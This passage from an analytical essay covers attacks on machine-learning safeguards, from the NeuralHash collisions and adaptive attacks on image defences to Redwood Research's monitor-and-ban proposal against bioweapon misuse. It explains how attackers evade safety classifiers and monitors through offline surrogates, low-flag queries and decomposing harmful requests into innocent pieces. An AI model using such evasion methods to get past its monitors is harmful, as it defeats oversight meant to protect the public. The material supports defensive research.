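On 18 August 2021, about two weeks after Apple announced the plan, a developer using the name Asuhariet Yvgar published a working copy of NeuralHash. He had found the code in iOS 14.3, which was already running on iPhones, and rebuilt it in Python. Within hours someone else produced a collision, two clearly different images with the same hash.

According to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, Apple answered that the extracted code was a generic version, not the final one, that this part of the system was never meant to be secret, and that a second, non-public algorithm on its servers would check the results. The first answer is the weakest. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected the final version to have collisions too, unless Apple redesigned the function.

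A collision between two arbitrary images is not enough to frame someone. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), a forger would need hashes from the encrypted list and more than 30 innocent images that match them, and would still have to get past the human reviewers. Researchers soon managed one of these steps. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* cites work by Struppek and colleagues, who imperceptibly altered images to match the hash of another image they had chosen.

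| Layer | Where it runs | Is it public? | What an attacker gains by knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash and the threshold | Phone | Yes | Can forge matches, or alter a forbidden image so that it no longer matches |
| List of hashes | Phone, encrypted | No | Can aim forgeries at real entries |
| Second hash | Apple's servers | No | Can try to make forgeries that match both functions |
| Human review | Apple's staff | In outline | Little, since a forged image still has to look like abuse |

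### Obscurity or a replaceable secret?

The second hash is a method and not a key, so Apple's reply could be called security by obscurity. But Apple planned to enforce the secrecy at least partly, by keeping the function on its own servers, where an attacker would have to break in or bribe someone to get it. Microsoft's older perceptual hash function, PhotoDNA, was less well protected. Microsoft never published the algorithm, but more than 150 organisations have used the tool, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it on their own machines from leaked code.

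Attackers outside Apple would also learn very little, in Swire's terms, from each attempt to fool the second hash. A spammer finds out after every message whether the filter blocked it, but someone trying to frame an iPhone user would have to get more than 30 forged images into the victim's photo library, and would then see only whether Apple disabled the account. If the account stayed open, the forger could not tell whether the second hash or a reviewer had rejected the images.

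Apple could replace the second hash without updating any phones, but not as quickly as two correspondents can change a key. Apple does not have the illegal images, so the child safety organisations would presumably have to compute a new list. Nobody can calculate how much work it would take to fool the second hash. Apple called it independent of NeuralHash but did not say how many images forged to match one would also match the other, and different models often share errors.

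In my view these gaps would matter a lot more if the second hash were the last layer.

According to Apple's document, the reviewers make the final decision, and they would see that forged matches were not abuse images. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, made the same point to Vice, saying that forgers could only "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images". The reviewers see low-resolution versions and can make mistakes, but a leak of the second hash would mainly waste their time. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secret because the protection of innocent users does not depend on it.

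Apple's reply does not cover evasion, because the later layers only remove false matches. They cannot catch a forbidden image that someone has altered so that NeuralHash no longer matches it. The blog Educated Guesswork called both evasion and forgery "pretty obvious" attacks, and said the extraction had not materially changed the situation. Offenders could avoid detection more easily by turning off iCloud Photos, since the phone would then hash nothing. The system could therefore catch only people who did not know about it or did not bother to avoid it.

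Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, complained that Apple never seemed to have considered "the adversarial context of the system as a whole". This is too harsh on the subject of false accusations, because Apple's review discusses deliberately altered images and explains which layers should reject them. The criticism is fairer about how the system would handle evasion.

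Later work also weakened Apple's case on accidental matches. An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first collision after about 2⁴⁸ images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found the first collision between different-looking, unaltered images after about 2¹⁶ (roughly 70,000). They found 12 such collisions, and none in a set of images without people. Apple reproduced all their results. These figures are not directly comparable with Apple's three in 100 million, because the researchers looked for matches between any two of their photos, while Apple compared photos with one fixed list. But they cast doubt on the assumption of independent errors, since a family's photo library contains many similar pictures of the same few faces.

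Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its privacy and security, so the four layers never faced real attackers. NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple has not disclosed its current purpose. They consider designing a perceptual hash that withstands white-box attacks a much harder open problem. Any scanner on users' devices has to withstand such attacks because its design cannot be kept secret.

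### Safeguard models with open weights

Others had to extract Cylance's and Apple's detectors, but some developers now publish safeguard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights that anyone can download. Every attacker on these models starts with white-box access and doesn't need to steal the weights or copy the model through queries.

Open-source software has the same drawback, but outside reviewers can make up for it by finding and fixing mistakes. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that this benefit is smaller for language models, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights the way programmers can read code and correct the faulty lines. Quick repairs such as extra safety training are not robust, so a lasting repair would probably require expensive retraining. Meanwhile, attackers can use the weights to improve their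 attacks. The paper concerns language models in general, but the argument should also apply to a classifier built from one.

How much an attacker gains depends on where the safeguard runs. People who run both the main model and its classifier on their own computers can switch the classifier off instead of having to fool it. Zingg and colleagues make this point about output filters, which developers can't enforce on local copies.

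A company that runs an open-weight classifier on its own servers is in a better position than one whose detector runs on users' devices. Attackers can practise offline, but they have to send the finished jailbreak to the company. The company can set its own threshold, train the classifier further on private examples or add a second, unpublished classifier. These measures resemble Apple's second hash. However, an attack developed on the published weights may still transfer to a slightly retrained version.

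The company can also replace its classifier when it learns of a weakness, much as Cylance patched its customers' machines. The developer of the open-weight model cannot do this for everyone, because it does not control the copies others have downloaded.

Offline practice also makes monitoring harder. An attacker who develops a jailbreak on the live service will usually leave a series of refused attempts that the company can notice, while one who has already tested it on a downloaded copy may need to send only one message.

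## The academic rule that a defence must be tested against someone who knows it

Cylance's and Apple's detectors ran on users' devices, so attackers could take a copy. Academic researchers usually give the attacker a copy even if the defence would run on a guarded server. They adopted this rule after defences that had passed their designers' tests failed, in several evaluations, against people who knew how they worked.

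Most of these defences were meant to stop adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The alteration to a photo may be too small for a person to see. An attacker with white-box access can find one quickly by using the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The standard attack takes many small steps in the direction that increases the error:

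xₙ₊₁ = Proj(xₙ + α · normalize(∇L(xₙ, y)))

Here xₙ is the image after *n* steps, *y* is its correct label, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, ∇L is the gradient of L, and α is the size of each step. Proj pulls the image back if it moves too far from the original. An attack may take a thousand steps, all on the attacker's own computer.

Researchers proposed many countermeasures. In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. They complained that neural network researchers were rediscovering what Lowd, Meek and others had learned from spam filters more than a decade earlier.

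### Three evaluations

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Each was supposed to recognise adversarial images so that the system could reject them, much as a chatbot's classifier screens messages. Carlini and Wagner tried three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows all the detector's parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

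Two of the detectors were neural networks trained on examples of attacks. On images of handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of the zero-knowledge attacker's attempts, but the perfect-knowledge attacker fooled them every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more. Where the detector was separate from the main model, Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single function with one extra label, "adversarial", and ran the usual gradient attack on it. Any image to which this function gave a wrong ordinary label had fooled both the model and the detector.

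All ten detectors failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only with simple images. Six were also much less effective against the zero-knowledge attacker than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness. The paper's attacks broke six completely and one partly. The two that held up were forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples. The better of the two labelled only 47% of the attacked images correctly.

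Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the designers change the defence after the test, the attacker must be able to see the new version and try again.

Adaptive testing then spread quickly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its designers had claimed, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an older defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' attacks,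 but no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, so the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

| Year | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | All 10 evaded |
| 2018 | 9 | 6 broken, 1 partly broken, 2 held |
| 2020 | 13 | All 13 lost much of their claimed accuracy |

The defences in these evaluations were not randomly sampled. Those in the 2020 evaluation, for instance, were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of the failure rate for defences in general. But expert reviewers had accepted these papers, and the designers had strong reasons to look for weaknesses. The record therefore gives good reason to place little weight on robustness figures that come only from a defence's own designers.

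### Hidden gradients

For seven of the nine defences in the 2018 evaluation, even an attacker with a complete copy of the defence could not get a useful gradient. The standard attack therefore stalled, and the designers mistook this for robustness. Athalye and colleagues call the problem obfuscated gradients. Some defences used operations like rounding, which have no meaningful slope. Others added randomness, or ran so many steps of computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

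The images that fooled the model still existed, and the attacker only needed another way to find them. Athalye and colleagues handled rounding by calculating the gradient as if the defence used a smooth approximation, and randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One defence resized each image at random and added a border of random width. Its designers' best attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging.

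Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. In its designers' own tests, the encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack but only 67% against a black-box attack, which used adversarial images made on a different model. This suggested that the white-box attack was weak, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and should therefore do at least as well. When Athalye and colleagues adapted the attack, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

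The designers of all nine defences had claimed that they would survive full disclosure, so this work doesn't show that secrecy is no help, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. It shows that an attack may fail because of its own weakness rather than the strength of the defence. Athalye and colleagues mention that one of the broken defences, which rebuilt images from small patches, might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt them.

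### Secret weights, surrogates and transfer

An attacker who cannot get a model's weights can prepare attacks on a surrogate model. The surrogates in Papernot's account learned from the hidden model's answers. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker trains a surrogate without those answers, using the real detector's training method on a different set of images of similar size and quality. They report that attacks prepared on such surrogates transferred to the real detectors.

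Biggio and Roli note that an attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm can use a surrogate classifier of another type. Even a "black-box" attacker knows what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on. Someone attacking a chatbot's classifier knows which topics it has to block.

Transferred attacks are less reliable than direct ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, cites work in which grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Secrecy that reduces success this much is worth keeping, but it protects very little if the attacker can keep trying without penalty.

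The academic rule is less strict than its reputation suggests. Athalye and colleagues ask designers to assume that the attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can query the system, but they allow the weights to stay secret. They object, however, to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is not more robust than one that takes one second.

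When a classifier runs on a company's servers, a threat model should treat the attacker's queries and computation separately. The company can limit queries to the classifier if accounts are hard to get, so assuming a query limit can be realistic. Assuming a limit on computation would be artificial, because the attacker can run a surrogate model on their own machines for as long as they like.

### From images to jailbreaks

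When researchers turned to language models, they partly abandoned adaptive testing, and many tested new defences only against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

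Researchers' assumptions about the attacker have changed somewhat. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, consider both black-box and white-box attackers. The black-box attacker may keep rewriting the prompt after each refusal and may use a surrogate model. Neither attacker has the training data or can train the model further or write the beginning of its answer. Of the 34 attacks the survey compares, 25 need only query access, three also need a surrogate model, and six need white-box access.

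White-box access also seems to help less with text than with images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to swap one word for another, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and note that skilled people routinely do better than automated methods. Keeping the weights secret therefore hinders a jailbreaker less than it hinders someone attacking an image classifier. The number of attempts and the attacker's skill probably matter more than access to the weights.

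Testing a model without filters can also exaggerate the danger. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran well-known jailbreak methods on 417 harmful requests, with filters checking both the prompts and the answers. Nearly every method was detected by at least one filter, so they suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the attacks' practical success. This correction is fair, since most companies use filters. But a company runs only one or two of them, not all those tested. The methods had also mostly been designed to get past the model's training, without any filter in mind, which makes the study's attacker less realistic.

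### The case for realistic attackers

Critics had objected to the academic attacker well before this. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a particular set of rules for attackers in the name of security must give at least one convincing example, even if only in rough outline, of a situation where those rules apply. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) said it was unclear how the usual measure of robustness, the share of altered test images that a model still labels correctly, applied to vision systems in actual use or to models in other fields.

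The best-known version of the criticism came from a group that included researchers at Meta and the Norton Research Group. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, took up a remark that they had heard from industry participants at a seminar: "Real attackers guess". They offered several kinds of evidence, which Apruzzese and colleagues summarised in a 2023 talk:

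- They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.
- A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 it had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small subset of the rest the researchers found tricks that had been around for decades.
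- Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are there to block attacks at scale, including attacks that rely on many queries. The final verdict draws on several layers and does not arrive at once, so a spammer learns less from each attempt.
- In a 2021 contest to evade a hidden phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

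The contest also shows why a query count is a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. The winners submitted last, and the third-placed team submitted first. If the winners spent that extra time on the problem, they saved queries by working longer. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in dollars. None counted human effort. The researchers argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common.

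The criticism applies especially well to network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real intruder has no access to the detector's gradients, and that these detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

There is good evidence of what ordinary attackers do, but much weaker evidence of what the best ones do. The phishing sample contained only cases in which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any adversarial page that made the detector confident the page was harmless. Incident databases have a similar gap, since a victim who notices the fraud may not know how the attacker chose the words. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they answered the question of whether real attackers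 compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The two camps also disagree less than the titles suggest. An attacker who guesses, sees the result and guesses again is adapting to the defence without computing any gradient. The phishing evidence counts against assuming that every attacker has the weights, but it does not justify testing a defence only with old attacks.

### Adding up the costs

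Raff and colleagues turned the realism argument into a calculation for companies in 2025. They define risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, and ask when a company should accept a less accurate model in exchange for robustness. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the company gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

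z = A · p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. That threshold leaves out the computation needed to train the robust model, which they say can easily be a hundred to a thousand times higher. They conclude that most companies should not bother.

They recognise that the answer changes when a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake. Keeping their other assumptions and letting *r* stand for the ratio of the two costs, the break-even point becomes

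z = r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p)

Suppose only one input in 10,000 is an attack. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the company should give up less than a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. If the attack is 1,000 times as harmful, the company should be willing to give up about 8.6 points. An AI developer worried about nerve agents is in the second position or a more extreme one, while a provider filtering ordinary spam is much closer to the first.

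Raff and colleagues prefer remedies outside the model where these are cheaper. A company can require a credit card to sign up, check whether customers use the product as they say they do, or retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. They consider white-box evasion impractical against the average company, but make an exception for products that attackers can take apart at home. In the Cylance case, they call robust machine learning one of the only viable options. This exception supports the older convention where the attacker has a copy of the product.

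The weak point in the calculation is *p*. A company can estimate it from past attacks, but attackers respond to what works. Once someone publishes an easy way past a filter, the share of attacks may rise within days, making last year's figure of little use.

### Whether a defence can fail, and how often

A worst-case test shows whether a capable attacker can break a defence. It does not measure how many people will try, how many of them have the skill, or how many will give up and do something easier. Nasr and colleagues say they did not study how hard each defence was to break. They think a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in the way that a cipher does. They are right about the comparison with ciphers, but a spam filter that forced every spammer to use that much computation on each campaign would still be a great success.

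Before release, a designer has no record of attacks on the new safeguard and can't measure how often it fails in use, so an adaptive test is the best evidence available. It is also the only sound way to choose between two designs, since both may score perfectly against old attacks. The testers should know how the safeguard works, but whether they should also have the weights depends on what the designer wants to find out. Testers with the weights may find mistakes faster and give a worst-case estimate, while testers without them come closer to showing what an outsider could do. In either case, they should record the queries, hours and expertise that a break required, so the designer can judge how hard the safeguard was to break.

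Once the service is running, the designer also needs to know how often attacks succeed. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the classifier's decisions by hand, which gives an upper limit on the share of attacks, though that limit can be rather high. If reviewers check 10,000 messages and find no attacks, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or 30 attacks a day on a service with 100,000 daily messages.

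An email provider can tolerate some missed spam because it can learn from those messages and adjust the filter. But when a single successful attack could help someone kill many people, the designer can't wait to see how often attacks succeed. Before release, the safeguard has to withstand a skilled, adaptive attacker who has any access the company can't show it has prevented.

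## Redwood Research's 2024 proposal: rely on catching and banning misusers

In academic tests, an attacker can fail repeatedly without losing anything, but someone who asks a company's chatbot for help with a biological weapon may lose the account and perhaps be contacted by the police. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris propose a defence based on this difference. They argue that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even with monitors that miss most harmful queries, as long as it bans the people it catches.

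The proposal began as a comment on Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). O'Gara expected that AI models might soon help people build biological weapons, and pointed out that companies had no reliable way to make the models refuse. Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a model, had improved little in a decade. On CIFAR-10, a simple test in which models sort small images into ten categories, even a limited attack still defeated the best defences on about 30% of inputs.

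O'Gara thought that adding a monitor would help less than people hoped, because attackers can fool monitors too. For example, Redwood itself had tried to train a highly reliable classifier for descriptions of injuries. After the project ended, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a violent passage that the classifier gave a 0.1% probability of describing an injury.

### The biology service

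Greenblatt and Shlegeris have in mind a small team of would-be terrorists who are not leading experts and would get stuck without help. They assume such a team would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, which would take hundreds or even thousands of queries. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, says he is not a biosecurity expert and doesn't know whether this assumption is right.

The company would first remove biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its main model, and check that the model knew little about the subject. Biologists who needed more would use a separate service, running a version of the model that had learned from the missing data. Redwood Research proposes these safeguards for it:

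1. Users identify themselves, for instance with a passport. They also pay perhaps five times the normal price, which discourages unnecessary use and helps to fund the other safeguards.
2. The company trains the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, although the proposal does not depend much on this.
3. Several monitors look for bioterrorism and attempted jailbreaks. They use different base models and training data. Some see only the query or only the answer, and others see a random paraphrase.
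4. Experts read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total, and may also read a few from every user.
5. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user, refers them to the FBI and considers suing them. It may also ban close associates for a time. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban.

A misuser therefore has to repeatedly get useful answers from the model while evading the monitors. The monitors report silently, like the hidden cameras in Swire's account, so the user doesn't find out that an attempt failed until the company bans them. Redwood also considers refusing moderately suspicious queries immediately or passing them to a less capable model, but notes that attackers could learn from the refusals. Because expert review takes time, the company might also pause users who have many queries waiting for review.

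The proposal does not help with open-weight models, as Redwood acknowledges. It also gets more complicated if customers are allowed to train the model further, because they could give it knowledge that the monitors lack.

### What the red team may know

Redwood would test the system with several red teams, each including experts in biology and in language models. The system should have a very high probability of detecting any team that sends about 50 varied bioterrorism queries. The testers know the general design but not necessarily the unpublished details. They may build a mock-up from open models, practise on it for as long as their resources allow, and hope that their attacks transfer to the real service.

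In this threat model, as under the academic rule, the attacker knows the method and can do a lot of computation offline. But the attacker has no copy of the monitors and risks a ban by probing the real ones.

A few red teams can't directly demonstrate a very low failure rate. If a company ran 500 complete attempts and detected every one, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such attackers would succeed. Measuring how often the monitors catch a single query takes far less work, but the company then has to calculate the chance of catching an attacker over many queries, which depends on how those queries are related. Testers whom the company exempts from bans can also learn from each detection, which a real attacker could not do.

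### Detection over many queries

In the discussion under the original post, O'Gara liked the plan but objected that it still relied on automated monitors. Without them, people would have to read everything. O'Gara assumed that the average ChatGPT Plus subscriber sends 300 queries a month and that a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each, or 75 minutes in total. At wages of $5 to $15 an hour, reviewing would cost $6.25 to $18.75 per $20 monthly subscription. O'Gara thought that monitors that attackers can often fool would not reduce this cost much without letting more misuse through.

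Greenblatt replied that the monitors could be quite bad. Suppose experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and a competent attacker's harmful queries have a 5% chance of being among them. As a filter this would be hopeless, since 95% of harmful queries get through. But an attacker who needs *n* queries has to escape detection *n* times. If the monitors catch each query independently with probability *p*, the chance that they catch the attacker before the end is

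1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The proposal depends on human reviewers to decide which flagged users to ban. A biologist who sends 1,000 harmless queries in a year has a 63% chance that at least one falls in the suspicious 0.1%. If the company banned everyone on the first flag, it would soon lose most of its honest customers. With reviewers checking flags first, the biologist will probably never notice.

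O'Gara accepted that Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, could probably catch 5% of harmful queries while flagging no more than 0.1% of safe ones, but still worried that attacks might improve. Image attacks were the main concern, since they could perhaps fool a monitor more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt replied that some monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's written answer. O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested any of these defences, so the numbers were hypothetical.

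The result is very sensitive to those numbers:

| Harmful queries needed | Chance of detection if monitors catch 5% | Chance of detection if monitors catch 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

**The number of queries.** In a footnote, Redwood Research concedes that the model might help mainly through an occasional brilliant idea, in which case between one and 30 queries could be dangerous. It doubts this but calls it a possible crux. If an attacker needs 30 queries, even monitors that catch 5% of them would let about one attacker in five finish. The figure of 100 queries comes from a discussion of GPT-4 and Claude 2. More capable models can give more help in each answer, so attackers could need fewer queries as models improve.

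**Offline practice.** An attacker with a good surrogate of the monitors can test queries on it and send only those that pass. If this reduced the catch rate per query from 5% to 0.5%, the company would catch only 39% of attackers who needed 100 queries, down from 99.4%. Attackers would have to need more than 1,000 queries for the company to catch 99.4% of them again. The 0.5% is only an illustration. The real reduction depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the monitors, so the company has reason to keep the monitors' details secret and to let the red team build the best surrogate it can.

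**Independence.** The formula assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, but a single trick might fool the monitors every time. Suppose half the attackers have found such a trick, while the monitors catch 10% of the other half's queries. The average catch rate is still 5%, yet half the attackers complete their 100 queries. Redwood's mixture of monitors, with random selection and paraphrasing, should make it harder for one trick to keep working. But O'Gara's post cites He and colleagues, who in 2017 fooled combinations of weak image defences with attacks adapted to them. Greenblatt suspected that high success rates in this kind of research came from attackers who could keep trying, which the bans are supposed to prevent. That reply seems fair, but it makes the proposal depend heavily on the bans.

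If 200 people independently try to build a bioweapon with the company's models, each with a 0.6% chance of success, about 1.2 will succeed on average, and there is a 70% chance that at least one does. Redwood raises this objection itself. It suggests that the company close the service or make its monitoring considerably more reliable once there are more than three open FBI investigations into such attempts. This would work well if attackers came one after another, since there is only about a 2% chance that anyone would finish before the company had caught four. It would help much less if 200 people started in the same week, because some could finish before the reviewers and the FBI had reacted.

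Small improvements in detection can have a large effect. If the monitors caught 10% of harmful queries instead of 5%, the chance that any of the 200 attackers finished would drop from 70% to about 0.5%.

All these figures assume that detection ends the attack. If a banned user can open another account, monitors that catch 5% of queries will make the attacker lose about five accounts per 100 queries. The 99.4% then means only that nearly every attacker will lose at least one account. Whether this matters depends on what an account costs and on what happens to its owner besides the ban.

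### What a flagged query costs

Most research on attacks against hidden classifiers measured an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that flagged queries should count for more, because they can lead to limits on an account or its closure. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

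Here Q_total is the total number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as forbidden, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flag. Redwood Research estimates from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that one flagged query costs as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

By this measure, existing attacks performed poorly. In tests on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of their queries were flagged. The attacks typically search for the boundary between allowed and forbidden images by repeated halving, as in Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, and about half of the guesses land on the forbidden side.

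Debenedetti and colleagues took a method that triggers fewer flags from an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. An attacker can likewise start from an allowed image and move towards the forbidden one in small steps until the first flag. With 1,000 possible steps, repeatedly halving the range takes about ten queries, about five of which are flagged. The step-by-step search may take 1,000 queries but produces only one flag. An attacker who accepts two flags can take large steps until the first flag and then small ones, which requires at most about 63 queries.

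They tested this on a commercial detector of sexual images:

| | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Stealthy attack | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The last column is calculated because the detector did not ban anyone. It assumes the attacker abandons an account after seven flags, the point at which Meta blocks a user from posting for a day. If the attacker lost an account with every flag, they would need 172 accounts for the ordinary attack and 79 for the stealthy one.

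These results support Redwood's basic point that enforcement changes which attacks are practical. But attackers also halved their losses once they took enforcement into account. Some other stealthy attacks saved much less relative to the extra queries they needed. One reduced flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 but needed at least 350 times as many queries in total.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe attacks prepared on a surrogate as perfectly stealthy, but with limited success rates. To train the surrogate on the real classifier's answers, however, attackers must also submit forbidden inputs, which get flagged.

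### Looking for related queries

A company can also look for signs that someone is developing an attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a defence that keeps recent queries in a buffer and reports new ones that are too similar to them. It should detect an attacker who tries a hundred slight variations of one image. The researchers considered this ability to remember past queries a new advantage for defenders, after so many defences had failed against white-box attackers.

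Attackers adapted again with OARS, an attack presented in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023). OARS also defeats a later defence that adjusts its own thresholds. The similarity test has a more basic difficulty, which is the trade-off between detection and false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how much such a defence can detect at a given false-positive rate. Designers had mostly chosen their thresholds by hand, based on what worked in tests. On a biology service, a looser definition of "similar" would catch more attackers who reword a request, but also more students who reword a question because they didn't understand the answer.

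### Harmful requests in harmless pieces

Similarity doesn't help much when an attacker asks a series of different questions that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a decomposition attack. The attacker uses a weak model without safeguards to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, asks a strong model those questions, and has the weak model combine the answers.

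They tested the method on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chosen so that weak models got them wrong and safety-trained models refused them. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the gain over guessing is smaller than the gain over asking directly. On models that refused less often, jailbreaks sometimes worked better.

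The pieces of split-up requests were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces. Training it on examples of the attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

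A detector that looks at users instead of single prompts can do better. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave them to a larger model to judge together, which raised that model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts also works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can flush out with harmless questions. But mixing in enough harmless questions still greatly increased false positives for every detector they tested.

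Redwood's argument requires a company to catch 5% of harmful queries while reviewing 0.1% of all queries, which means using a very strict threshold. A company cannot tell from an AUC of 0.86 whether it would achieve this, because AUC averages performance over every possible threshold.

Splitting a request also gives the monitors more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose an attacker replaces one query that the monitors would catch 5% of the time with 12 questions, the limit that Brown and colleagues allowed per task. If the monitors catch each question 0.4% of the time, they will catch at least one 4.7% of the time, so splitting barely lowers the attacker's risk. It helps the attacker only if the chance of catching each question is less than about a twelfth of the chance of catching the original query. Tests of monitors should therefore report the chance of detection per completed task as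 well as per query.

### How cheap are new accounts?

Brown and colleagues recognise that an attacker could evade a user-level detector by rotating between accounts, but they expect this to cost money and create new patterns that the company can detect.

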